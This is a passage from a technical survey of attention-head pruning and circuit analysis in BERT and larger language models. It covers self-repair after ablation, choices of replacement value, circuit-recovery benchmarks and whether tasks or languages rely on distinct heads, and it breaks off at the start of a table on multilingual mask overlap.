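The clearest counterexample to the second and third steps comes from a study that didn't use pruning. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small predicts the name that ends a sentence. GPT-2 small is a text-generating model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, as in BERT. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The paper traces the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a part of the model that carries out one behavior, ideally with a known role for each component.

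In this circuit, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others steer attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues measured success by comparing the two names' logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and found that the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. They identified eight of these "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others attended to both names or mainly to the wrong one.

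If a pruning loop removed the three name movers first, the model would still have about 95% of its original lead, so the mask would pass even a strict threshold. The remaining heads would include the backup heads, and a researcher following the three steps would conclude that the model uses the backup heads to copy names and doesn't use the name movers. Both conclusions would be wrong for the intact model. A gradient score might well rank the name movers high enough to prevent this particular mistake, but passing the threshold doesn't rule it out.

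Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that some backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, outside this task, so backup may not be their only role. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal in the model's vectors, and that the earliest one usually acts on it and makes the rest unnecessary. That would explain why later heads take over when earlier ones are removed. The paper also presents evidence against this as a general account. For instance, heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have such substitutes.

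### How later layers hide the damage

Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. To measure it, they compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit of the right answer when everything else is held fixed. The total effect also includes how later layers respond. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later layers have compensated for the other 0.3.

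*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. It replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For middle layers, changes later in the network made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the leading answer's logit. Some of this compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that logit but lowered it less after the replacement.

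Self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout was the cause because it switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favor networks with substitutes for those parts.

Whole layers are a coarse unit, so Rushing and Nanda replaced single heads, and they used ordinary text instead of one task. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

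Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before predicting a token, these models divide the final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else responds, the right answer's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

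where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and a vector that gets about 2% shorter, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the missing head takes away 0.51, for a total loss of 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to be replaceable, though no other head has taken over its work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they call the figure a rough indication.

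#### Compensation in the intact model

Two papers from 2026 suggest that much apparent repair is the removal of an effect that was already present before pruning. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to a model's vectors in normal use. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Removing a contribution would therefore also remove the correction to it, which makes the loss look smaller.

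*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a similar case for single heads. It describes heads as already opposing each other in the intact model, so that ablation reveals the opposition but does not create it. The work on neighboring layers did not find this effect in GPT-2, but this paper finds it among the heads of GPT-2's name-copying circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the same circuit to two heads that normally make the correct name less likely.

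Using gradients doesn't avoid compensation by later layers, because the backward pass includes their response. Suppose a head adds $x$ to the right logit and a later block always responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Turning the head down by 1% lowers the logit by $0.003x$, so the derivative reflects a total effect of $0.3x$, the same as removing the head entirely. But a derivative at $\xi_h = 1$ may not register a backup head that becomes active only after a large change.

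Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair needn't prevent researchers from finding important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, and they will still stand out if their measured effects shrink by half. The risk of misjudging a head is greatest near the pruning threshold, which in BERT will usually fall among the many heads with similar, low scores. The evidence on self-repair comes from models that generate text, though, and these studies did not test how strongly it affects a fine-tuned BERT classifier.

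### Zeros, averages and corrupted inputs

Setting $\xi_h = 0$ replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, which the head may never produce on real text. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, so performance could drop because the inputs are unusual as well as because information is missing. Wang and colleagues add that later layers may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found that replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results.

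They used average outputs instead, which removes whatever varies between inputs and preserves whatever stays the same. Averaging over their original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the circuit relies on, so they averaged over sentences of the same form with three different names.

A third option is to run the model on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with other names, and insert the head's output from that run. The head really does produce this vector on some input, although it may still clash with the outputs of the other heads. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the head-importance score to this case:

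$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\left(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

Here $C(x_i)$ is the component's output on the original input, $C(x_i')$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $F$ is any measure of performance. The component can be a head, one of its queries, keys or values, or a feed-forward block. Replacing $C(x_i')$ with zeros and using the loss as $F$ gives the original score. Removing the absolute value instead gives attribution patching, a common method for estimating the effect of swapping activations between two inputs.

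The value used to replace a head's output can change which heads survive. Suppose a head's output is a single number, 5.1 on one input and 4.9 on another, and the gradient is 0.2 on both. If the replacement is zero, the score is the average of 1.02 and 0.98, which is 1. If the replacement is the head's average output, 5, the score is 0.02. The first score is high because the head supplies a large constant, even though its output conveys almost nothing about the input.

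A model doesn't need a head to supply a constant. Asiaee shows that one can replace a unit with a fixed number $c$ and add its effect to the next layer's bias, which gives exactly the same result with a smaller network. The second-order estimate of the damage also gives the best value for $c$:

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

where $a_s$ is the unit's value on example $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to it. The formula requires the sum of the $h_s$ to be positive. If every $g_s$ is zero and every $h_s$ is the same, $c^*$ is just the average. Otherwise it moves towards the values on examples where the loss is most sensitive. With values of 4 and 6, zero slopes, and curvatures of 3 and 1, the best constant is 4.5 instead of 5.

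Zeros remain the right choice for an engineer who plans to delete the heads without adjusting any biases, because deleting a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero. For interpretation, it is usually better to replace the output with its average or with the output from a corrupted input, because this tests whether the model needs the information the head carries.

### Can the score find a known circuit?

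If researchers already know which components carry out a behavior, they can check whether high importance scores identify them. Conmy and colleagues did this with five circuits from earlier work. Three came from language models: name copying, completing a year with a later one ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), and filling in variable names in Python documentation. The other two came from tiny transformers that a program had built to carry out known algorithms, so the correct components were known with certainty.

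Their own method, ACDC, prunes the connections between components. It starts at the output and moves backwards, replacing one connection at a time with its value on a corrupted input. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. They also tested a learned mask, similar to the gates that Voita and colleagues trained.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen component of the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen component outside it. A random ranking would give 0.5.

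| Circuit | Importance score, corrupted input | Importance score, zeros | Learned mask, corrupted input | Learned mask, zeros | ACDC, corrupted input | ACDC, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Later year | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Python documentation | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Program: proportions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
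| Program: reversing a list | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The importance score always did better than guessing, but only modestly on the two GPT-2 circuits (the first two rows). Its results barely changed with the replacement value, while the other methods' results changed drastically. Replacement values from corrupted inputs mostly worked better for the language models, and zeros worked better for the artificial ones.

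The first three rows need some caution because people identified those circuits by hand. They may have missed components or included unnecessary ones, and a method would lose points for disagreeing with their mistakes.

#### Do newer gradient methods find the backups?

Gradient scores became a standard starting point for finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues note that follow-up work by Syed, Rager and Conmy got very good results by applying the gradient approximation to the connections between components instead of the components themselves. But the improvement didn't extend to redundant components. In a toy model where either of two heads could produce the output alone, the importance score found neither head and ACDC found only one.

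*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well several methods find the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, using the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing each head alone | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 0.65 |
| Gradients averaged along a path between inputs | 0.58 |
| Gradients after removing the name movers | 0.77 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 |

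The first three methods use only the intact model, where the backups do little. Computing the gradients after removing the name movers works better, which supports recomputing importance scores after each round of pruning. The best method compares each head's importance before and after the removal to find heads that become important. But it requires knowing the main heads in advance, and researchers pruning for an unfamiliar task wouldn't know them.

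### Does the pruned model work the same way inside?

A subnetwork could compute the right answers differently from the original model. Interchange interventions test for this. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and records the prediction. Doing this in both the original and pruned models shows whether the remaining parts respond to the change in the same way.

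Asiaee applied this test to small image classifiers, replacing units in the last layer before the output with constants. The paper chose the units by multiplying the variance of each unit's value by the squared size of its outgoing weights. This is the quadratic damage estimate when the unit feeds directly into the logits. With 75% of the units left, one pruned classifier agreed with the original on 86% of the interventions. Agreement fell to 68% with half the units left and 48% with a quarter.

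A more flexible version replaced each removed unit with a weighted combination of the remaining ones. With half the units gone, the classifier still labeled 86% to 87% of test images correctly. But in the intervention test it agreed with the original only 28% of the time, compared with 54% when the units were chosen at random. So a pruned model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still behave very differently from the original when someone changes its internal values.

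The paper also derives a guarantee. Suppose that in every intervention the original model's top label leads the next by at least $\gamma$, and let $D$ be the average squared distance between the two models' logits. The models then agree on at least a share

$$1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

of the interventions. With $D = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 4$, this is 94%. The guarantee is weak when some predictions are close calls, since even a tiny change in the logits can then switch the label.

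These experiments covered units in image classifiers, so the same percentages may not apply to attention heads in BERT. But the same test could be run on heads, by copying a surviving head's output from one sentence to another in both the full and the pruned model and comparing how the two models' predictions change.

### Controls that make the inference stronger

The simplest control is a set of random masks of the same size, tested without retraining. Drawing many masks is better because their performance varies widely. On MultiNLI, the random subnetworks of Prasanna and colleagues had a standard deviation of 19 points before retraining. The masks should also keep the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned model. Otherwise, the pruned model might perform better only because the random masks emptied an important layer, which would be little evidence that the particular surviving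 heads matter.

A harder test looks for substitutes among the pruned heads. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs about as well as the full model, which is roughly what a retention threshold checks. They call it complete if the two also stay close when one removes the same heads from both. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit $C$, the gap

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

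should be small, where $M$ is the full model and $F$ measures performance. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads that can each do the whole task. A subnetwork with only the first group is faithful. But removing that group leaves the subnetwork with nothing, while the full model still works, so the test exposes the missing group.

Wang and colleagues' own circuit shows how demanding this test is. It reached 87% of the full model's lead for the right name, and it passed when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, compared with an original lead of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's performance, so performance alone would have favored it, even though it left out heads they knew to be relevant.

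Researchers should also check whether their search appears to succeed on a model that lacks the behavior. Conmy and colleagues shuffled weights within each layer of a model, which destroyed the behavior under study but kept the typical size of the model's internal values. They then used each method to search for a subnetwork that reproduced the original model's predictions. All the methods did much better on the real model. But when removed parts were replaced with zeros, the importance score and the learned mask also made some progress on the shuffled model, which suggests that these methods can partly construct a behavior by choosing what to switch off.

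Finally, a claim about what a head does should hold on inputs that weren't used to find it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the name-copying circuit on new sentence forms and notes that little earlier work on circuits had done anything similar. Wang and colleagues did, however, use their circuit to predict a failure. Because the model finds the answer by detecting which name appears twice, adding a sentence that repeats the right name should lead it to the wrong one. With that sentence added, GPT-2 gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the other name. Making such a prediction requires knowing what the heads do, which a list of surviving heads doesn't show.

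## Do different tasks rely on different heads?

Different tasks rely partly on different heads. Most of the heads that matter for one task also matter for others, both in BERT and in larger text-generating models, but some other heads matter much more for one task than for the rest. The apparent number of these task-specific heads depends on the task, the model and how researchers choose the heads. Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about it.

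### What would count as a task-specific head?

Pruning can leave different heads after two fine-tuning runs on the same task. If it leaves partly different heads for sentiment and entailment, that is therefore only weak evidence that the two tasks need different heads.

Do, Saran and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning for Performance*, built idiom and metaphor classifiers for Konkani, an Indian language, on top of mBERT. For each task, they removed the 12 heads with an importance score of zero. Accuracy rose from 82% to 83% on idioms but fell from 88% to 78% on metaphors. They conclude that metaphors depend on a wider spread of heads. But the metaphor test set had only 40 sentences, so the drop amounts to four more mistakes. They also tested each pruned model only on its own task, which can't show whether the two tasks need different heads.

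A better test removes the heads that are important for task A and measures the damage to both tasks, then does the same with the heads for task B. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, turned this idea into a dissociation score. Let $H_A$ be the most important heads for task A, and let $R_A(H)$ be the share of the full model's performance on A that remains after removing the heads $H$. Then

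$$D_A = R_A(H_B) - R_A(H_A), \qquad D_B = R_B(H_A) - R_B(H_B)$$

If both scores are positive, each task suffers more from losing its own heads than from losing the other task's heads. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. One positive score isn't enough, as these invented results show:

| Heads removed | Performance left on A | Performance left on B |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for A | 70% | 75% |
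| Most important for B | 90% | 95% |

Here $D_A$ is 20 points and $D_B$ is −20 points, so the heads chosen for A matter more for both tasks. The positive $D_A$ is therefore not evidence that task A has its own heads.

### How much do BERT's subnetworks overlap?

Michel and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between the effects of removing heads on two datasets for the same task, which gives a baseline for comparing different tasks. They describe the most important heads as "universally" important, but both datasets test the same skill, so the finding only covers different kinds of text. A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one dataset account for just a quarter of the variation on the other. We should therefore expect only moderate agreement between tasks, even if they use similar heads.

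Prasanna and colleagues counted the heads shared by the subnetworks for each pair of GLUE tasks. They found somewhat more overlap than they would expect if the heads survived independently. The subnetworks kept 49% of the heads on average, so two unrelated subnetworks would share about half their heads by chance. MRPC (paraphrase) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), for example, shared over half of theirs.

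The overlaps didn't follow the type of task either. MRPC and QQP both test paraphrase, yet their subnetworks overlapped less than those of MRPC and MNLI, which tests entailment. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that overlaps may reflect shared shortcuts in the datasets, or patterns that several heads encode together. Subnetwork size could also matter, since a larger subnetwork will share more heads with any other.

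#### Do the surviving heads track linguistic relations?

If subnetworks succeed because they contain linguistic knowledge, the surviving heads should tend to have attention patterns that could carry it. Prasanna and colleagues tested this by training a small image classifier to sort pictures of attention weights into five types:

- attention to the previous or next token
- even attention across a sentence
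- attention to punctuation and special tokens
- a mixture of the first and third types
- everything else, which they call heterogeneous

They treated the share of heterogeneous patterns as a rough upper limit on how much non-trivial linguistic information the heads could carry. A head's survival in all five runs had almost no correlation with having a heterogeneous pattern (0.015). They then weighted the attention by the size of the vectors it gathers, because a token can get a lot of attention and still contribute little. The correlation was still only 0.025.

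The classifier's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.81 on raw attention and 0.74 on weighted attention. Its errors would weaken a real correlation but probably wouldn't hide a strong one. A bigger limitation is that attention to a neighboring word can also be useful for language, and combinations of heads may encode relations that no single head shows. Prasanna and colleagues think it's more likely that models can do the GLUE tasks without much linguistic knowledge.

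### Removing each task's most important heads

Li, Wang and colleagues trained each model on several tasks at once and looked for double dissociations. They used the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, but removed the 30% of heads with the *highest* scores for a task, rather than the lowest, all in one step. Their five tasks were MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 and AG's News, which sorts news stories into four topics. They tested seven models, including three sizes of BERT and two early GPT models, with three random seeds each.

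The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT base lost when heads were removed after it had been trained on all five tasks. The fourth column averages the losses from removing the heads of each of the other tasks, and the last column gives the dissociation score.

| Task | Full accuracy | Loss: own heads removed | Loss: another task's heads removed | Loss: random heads removed | Dissociation |
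|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.9% | 25.7 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 7.3% |
| QQP | 87.6% | 18.2 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 5.3% |
| QNLI | 90.3% | 32.8 | 23.9 | 5.2 | 9.8% |
| AG's News | 94.5% | 14.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 11.1% |
| SST-2 | 92.1% | 9.6 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 3.3% |

(The paper's summary row swaps the scores for QNLI and AG's News; these follow from its accuracies.)

Accuracy on every task fell most when that task's own heads were removed, so the heads are somewhat specialized. But on four of the five tasks, removing another task's heads lowered accuracy roughly 70% to 75% as much. Only AG's News seems to depend mainly on its own heads.

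This is expected given how much the sets overlap. Any two tasks shared 58% to 84% of their most important heads, compared with 30% by chance. Each set contains about 43 heads, so two tasks had 25 to 36 in common, and the whole difference in damage comes from the other 7 to 18.

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained models on each of the ten possible pairs of tasks. All the dissociation scores were positive, but some were tiny. In BERT base trained on MNLI and SST-2, the score was 13.8% for MNLI but only 0.2% for SST-2, which is little evidence that SST-2 has its own heads. The researchers counted a pair as distinctly specialized only if its average score was at least 10%, and four of the ten pairs met this threshold in BERT base. Two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, averaged 13.4% and 10.9% over all ten pairs.

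#### Where does the specialization come from?

Fine-tuning seems to produce most of the difference between tasks. When Li, Wang and colleagues froze BERT's encoder and trained only the output layers, the average score over the ten pairs fell from 8.8% to about 2.5%. This is consistent with Michel and colleagues' translation model, in which heads became unequal in importance during training, though that model learned only one task.

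Tasks that were more similar had lower dissociation scores. This held for four measures of similarity, one of which uses the models' sentence vectors to predict brain scans of people reading. All four depend on the models used to compute them.

The content of the tasks seems to matter more to this pattern than the format of the input, although the check covers only two pairs of tasks. MNLI, QNLI and QQP present two texts, while AG's News and SST-2 present one. The average score was 12.7% for pairs of tasks with different formats and 3.0% for pairs with the same format. To separate format from content, Li, Wang and colleagues made a version of AG's News that shows two stories and asks whether they have the same topic. If format were the cause, this version should have been less distinct from QNLI and more distinct from SST-2 than the original was. The score with QNLI instead rose slightly,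 from 10.1% to 10.6%, and the score with SST-2 rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

Format strongly affected how much the model depended on its important heads. In the models trained with QNLI, removing the top heads for the original AG's News lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 85.9%. For the two-story version, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 56.2%, which is close to chance. Comparing two texts requires moving information between them, and only attention does that. This is consistent with the large drop in translation quality when encoder-decoder attention was pruned.

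#### Training only a task's important heads

A model trained on several tasks at once often does worse on some of them than a model trained on that task alone. Li, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making the heads more specialized. They first trained the model normally, then scored the heads for each task. In roughly the last 10% of training, they updated only the most important heads for each task, up to 30% of the total. The whole model still ran, and the parameters outside the attention layers trained as before.

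This raised the average GLUE test score of all five models tested, by 0.76 points on average. About half of that gain came from CoLA, the grammar task, where scores rose by 3.6 points. The resulting models also scored slightly higher on average than separate models fine-tuned for each task.

An ablation on BERT base suggests that the choice of heads matters. The average score on the development sets was 82.6 with normal training, 82.7 when training on each task updated a random 30% of the heads, and 83.4 when it updated the most important 30%. The choice accounted for a smaller share of the gain when the models were trained further on four labeled film reviews from a new dataset. Accuracy was 72.2% with normal training, 77.8% with random heads and 80.5% with the important ones, so most of the gain came from giving each task its own subset, even a random one.

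Restricting the updates from the start of training worked less well, perhaps because the heads had barely specialized by then and the scores had little to measure.

### A model with 4,608 heads

Large text-generating models can often do a task without fine-tuning, using only an instruction or a few solved examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used the gradient score to find which heads in-context learning requires. They studied OPT-66B, an open 66-billion-parameter model with 64 layers of 72 heads, on 14 English tasks in question answering, common sense and language understanding.

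For each task, they ranked the heads once and removed them in steps of 10%, lowest scores first. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. That is more than BERT could lose in Michel and colleagues' experiments, although both teams judged this from plots. The feed-forward blocks were harder to remove without hurting accuracy. Removing 70% of the heads together with 20% of the blocks lowered average accuracy by 5 points when the prompt had no solved examples.

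Accuracy on two tasks rose after 70% of the heads were removed. This may mean the full model was doing little better than guessing on those tasks, in which case we can't use them to tell which heads are needed.

#### How far did the tasks share heads?

The head rankings were positively correlated for every pair of tasks. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by pruning the model for one task using another task's ranking. They chose a difficult case, using the ranking from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, to prune the model for COPA and Winogrande, two common-sense tasks whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.13 with ReCoRD's. Pruning half the heads barely affected accuracy on either task, but pruning 70% sharply reduced it on both.

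Even so, ReCoRD shared 71% of its top 30% of heads with COPA and 76% with Winogrande. These figures are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.13. Two rankings that share 71% of their top 30% but are otherwise unrelated should have a rank correlation of about 0.37. For the correlation to be only 0.13, the less important heads would have to be in largely opposite orders in the two rankings. The overlap is probably the better guide, since it fits the pruning results. It also explains the sharp fall at 70%, by which point pruning by ReCoRD's ranking has removed about 400 of the 1,382 most important heads for COPA.

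Bansal and colleagues also averaged the heads' scores over all 14 tasks to get a general ranking, which they tested on two new tasks. On MathQA, a set of math problems, the general ranking came within 1 or 2 points of the ranking made for that task. It did less well on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

Tasks may share heads partly because many of them use the same basic operations. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Bansal and colleagues measured how well each head did this on repeated random text, unrelated to any of the tasks. Removing the 20% of heads with the lowest average importance left most of the model's total ability to find earlier matches, and that ability declined steeply only after 40% of heads were removed. Heads that are good at finding matches therefore tend to be important for the tasks.

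The test format may be another reason that tasks share heads. In nearly all of the 14 tasks, the model chooses between given answers, so some of the shared heads could be involved in handling that format rather than in the skill being tested.

### What newer models add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the BERT finding that tasks share a core set of heads, with some specialization. They also find single heads that are far more specialized than any in the BERT studies. Most of the newer studies use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

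#### Five heads for math

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for small sets of heads that a skill depends on. Testing every head separately would take over a thousand runs for a model with 1,024 heads, so they switched off many random sets of heads and measured accuracy each time. They then looked for a few heads that could explain the results, by minimizing

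$$\frac{1}{2M}\left\|y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracies from $M$ runs, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $\Phi$ records which heads were removed in each run. The vector $x$ contains the estimated effect of removing each head, and the last term pushes most of these effects to zero. The method assumes that the effects add up, so it ignores interactions between heads. It still worked well on Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the five heads it found with 100 runs lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 48 points. Removing the five heads found by a search that took 5,120 runs lowered it by 55 points.

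The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the top five heads for math or for code. The general tests cover knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Model | Math heads: math | Math heads: general | Code heads: code | Code heads: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
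| Qwen 2.5 3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |

These gaps are much larger than the dissociation scores in BERT. They also hold across datasets that test the same skill. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60 points, and pruning the heads found with arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37 points.

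Earlier work on arithmetic provides independent evidence of what two of the math heads do. It found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing just these two heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 35 points.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models have more localized skills. Their table supports this only partly, since removing the math heads did less damage in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the two smaller ones.

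The specificity is also partly due to how they selected the heads. Their search sometimes returned "universal" heads, whose removal damages many skills at once, and they filtered these out. Removing one such head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered math accuracy by 81 points, code by 63 and the general tests by 38. So a skill can depend as heavily on heads that other skills also need as on heads of its own. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

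In the two smaller Llama models, they found heads that seem to be used for a particular test format. Removing one of these heads reduced accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests to the level of guessing, whatever the subject, but barely affected general language tests. This makes it more plausible that some of the overlap in OPT-66B came from the format of the tasks.

#### Evidence against task-specific circuits

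In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the five other tasks. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic, name copying and science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the heads and feed-forward blocks that ranked in the top 10% by importance on at least half of the task's examples.

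Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than removing another task's circuit, by only 0.7 points with one gradient-based score but by 5.4 points with a second scoring method. The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Under the first method, two tasks' circuits shared 56% of their combined components on average, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%.

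This doesn't necessarily contradict Bair and colleagues, because the two studies removed different components. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components in the first method's circuits were feed-forward blocks. Each block processes every token in its layer, so it isn't surprising that removing several harms every task. Li and Subramani's circuits also included the components that all tasks need, while Bair and colleagues filtered out universal heads. Li and Subramani's result is therefore good evidence that a task's most important components are mostly not specific to it, but it doesn't rule out a few task-specific heads among them.

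#### Several sets of heads can do the same task

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, kept the weights of four Llama 3 models fixed and learned a gate between 0 and 1 for every head. They trained the gates twice, once with a small push towards 1 and once with a small push towards 0. A head is helping if its gate stays near 1 despite the push towards 0, and interfering if its gate stays near 0 despite the push towards 1. If the gate follows the push both times, the head is irrelevant.

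About 26% of heads helped with grammar tasks, 27% with common-sense questions and 53% with math. Which heads these were often depended on the random seed:

| Task | Heads that helped in all ten runs | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7% to 1.5% | 68% to 73% |
| Common sense | 3% to 19% | 57% to 75% |
| Math | 18% to 38% | 74% to 81% |

The ranges cover the four models. The weights were the same in every run, so the disagreement can't come from differences between fine-tuned models. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task. If so, two masks for different tasks may differ only because the search found different sets. Math has a larger stable core, which may be why Bair and colleagues could find math heads reliably.

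#### How the score affects the overlap

The choice of score also affects how separate tasks look. *CASS* (2026), a study of how to merge several models into one, ranks heads by selectivity, which compares a head's contribution to one task with its average contribution over all tasks. The top 20% of heads overlapped little between most tasks, though coding and math shared a moderate number. But no head can be above its own average on every task, so this score excludes universal heads by design.

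*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) removed heads and measured the effect on text that models had memorized from different domains. The heads ranked highest by this measure can include ones that matter for every domain, but the top 20% of heads still overlapped less between domains than within them. The overlap between domains shrank as models grew. In a 32-billion-parameter model, about 1.4% of heads were important for every domain.

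Translation models also have general-purpose heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) scored heads on 50 kinds of phrases whose translation depends on context. Some heads helped with several kinds, and the paper links this to the way training on one kind can improve translation of another.

#### When one task's head harms another

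A shared head may hurt some of the tasks it affects. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal *improves* performance on a task. They tested each head alone, took the ten best candidates, and tried every combination of up to three. They chose the heads on one set of examples and measured the effect on another. Accuracy rose on all four tasks in each of the three models. Most of the 12 gains were between 1 and 3 points, but removing heads from the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%.

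Nguyen and colleagues also show how normal training could produce such a head. Suppose a feature $U$ is 1 or −1 at random. Task A should ignore it, while the right answer for task B includes $aU$. In their simplified model, $U$ gets the same weight in both tasks, so the best compromise is a weight of $a/2$, which gives each task a squared error of $a^2/4$. They prove that training can concentrate the conflicting feature in a single head. Removing that head sets the weight to zero, so the error falls to 0 on task A and rises to $a^2$ on task B. The head therefore hurts task A even though it is part of the best solution for the two tasks together. They present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the gains in real language models.

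## Do different languages rely on different heads?

In the multilingual models that researchers have studied, the heads that matter most in one language usually matter in the others too. Several studies also find a smaller number of heads that matter mainly for one language. In text-generating models, switching these off reduces performance in that language more than in the others. The number of such heads and the layers that contain them vary between studies, largely because researchers use different methods to find them.

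### How much do the masks overlap?

Choenni et al. (2023) pruned XLM-R for three tasks in five languages each. The simplest way to compare two languages is to count the heads that both masks keep, but masks that keep most of a model's heads will share many by chance. If the English mask keeps 102 of 144 heads, it should include about 71% of a randomly chosen set of heads.

| Task | Heads kept for German | Heads kept for English | German heads also kept for English | Expected by chance |
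|---|---|---|---|---|
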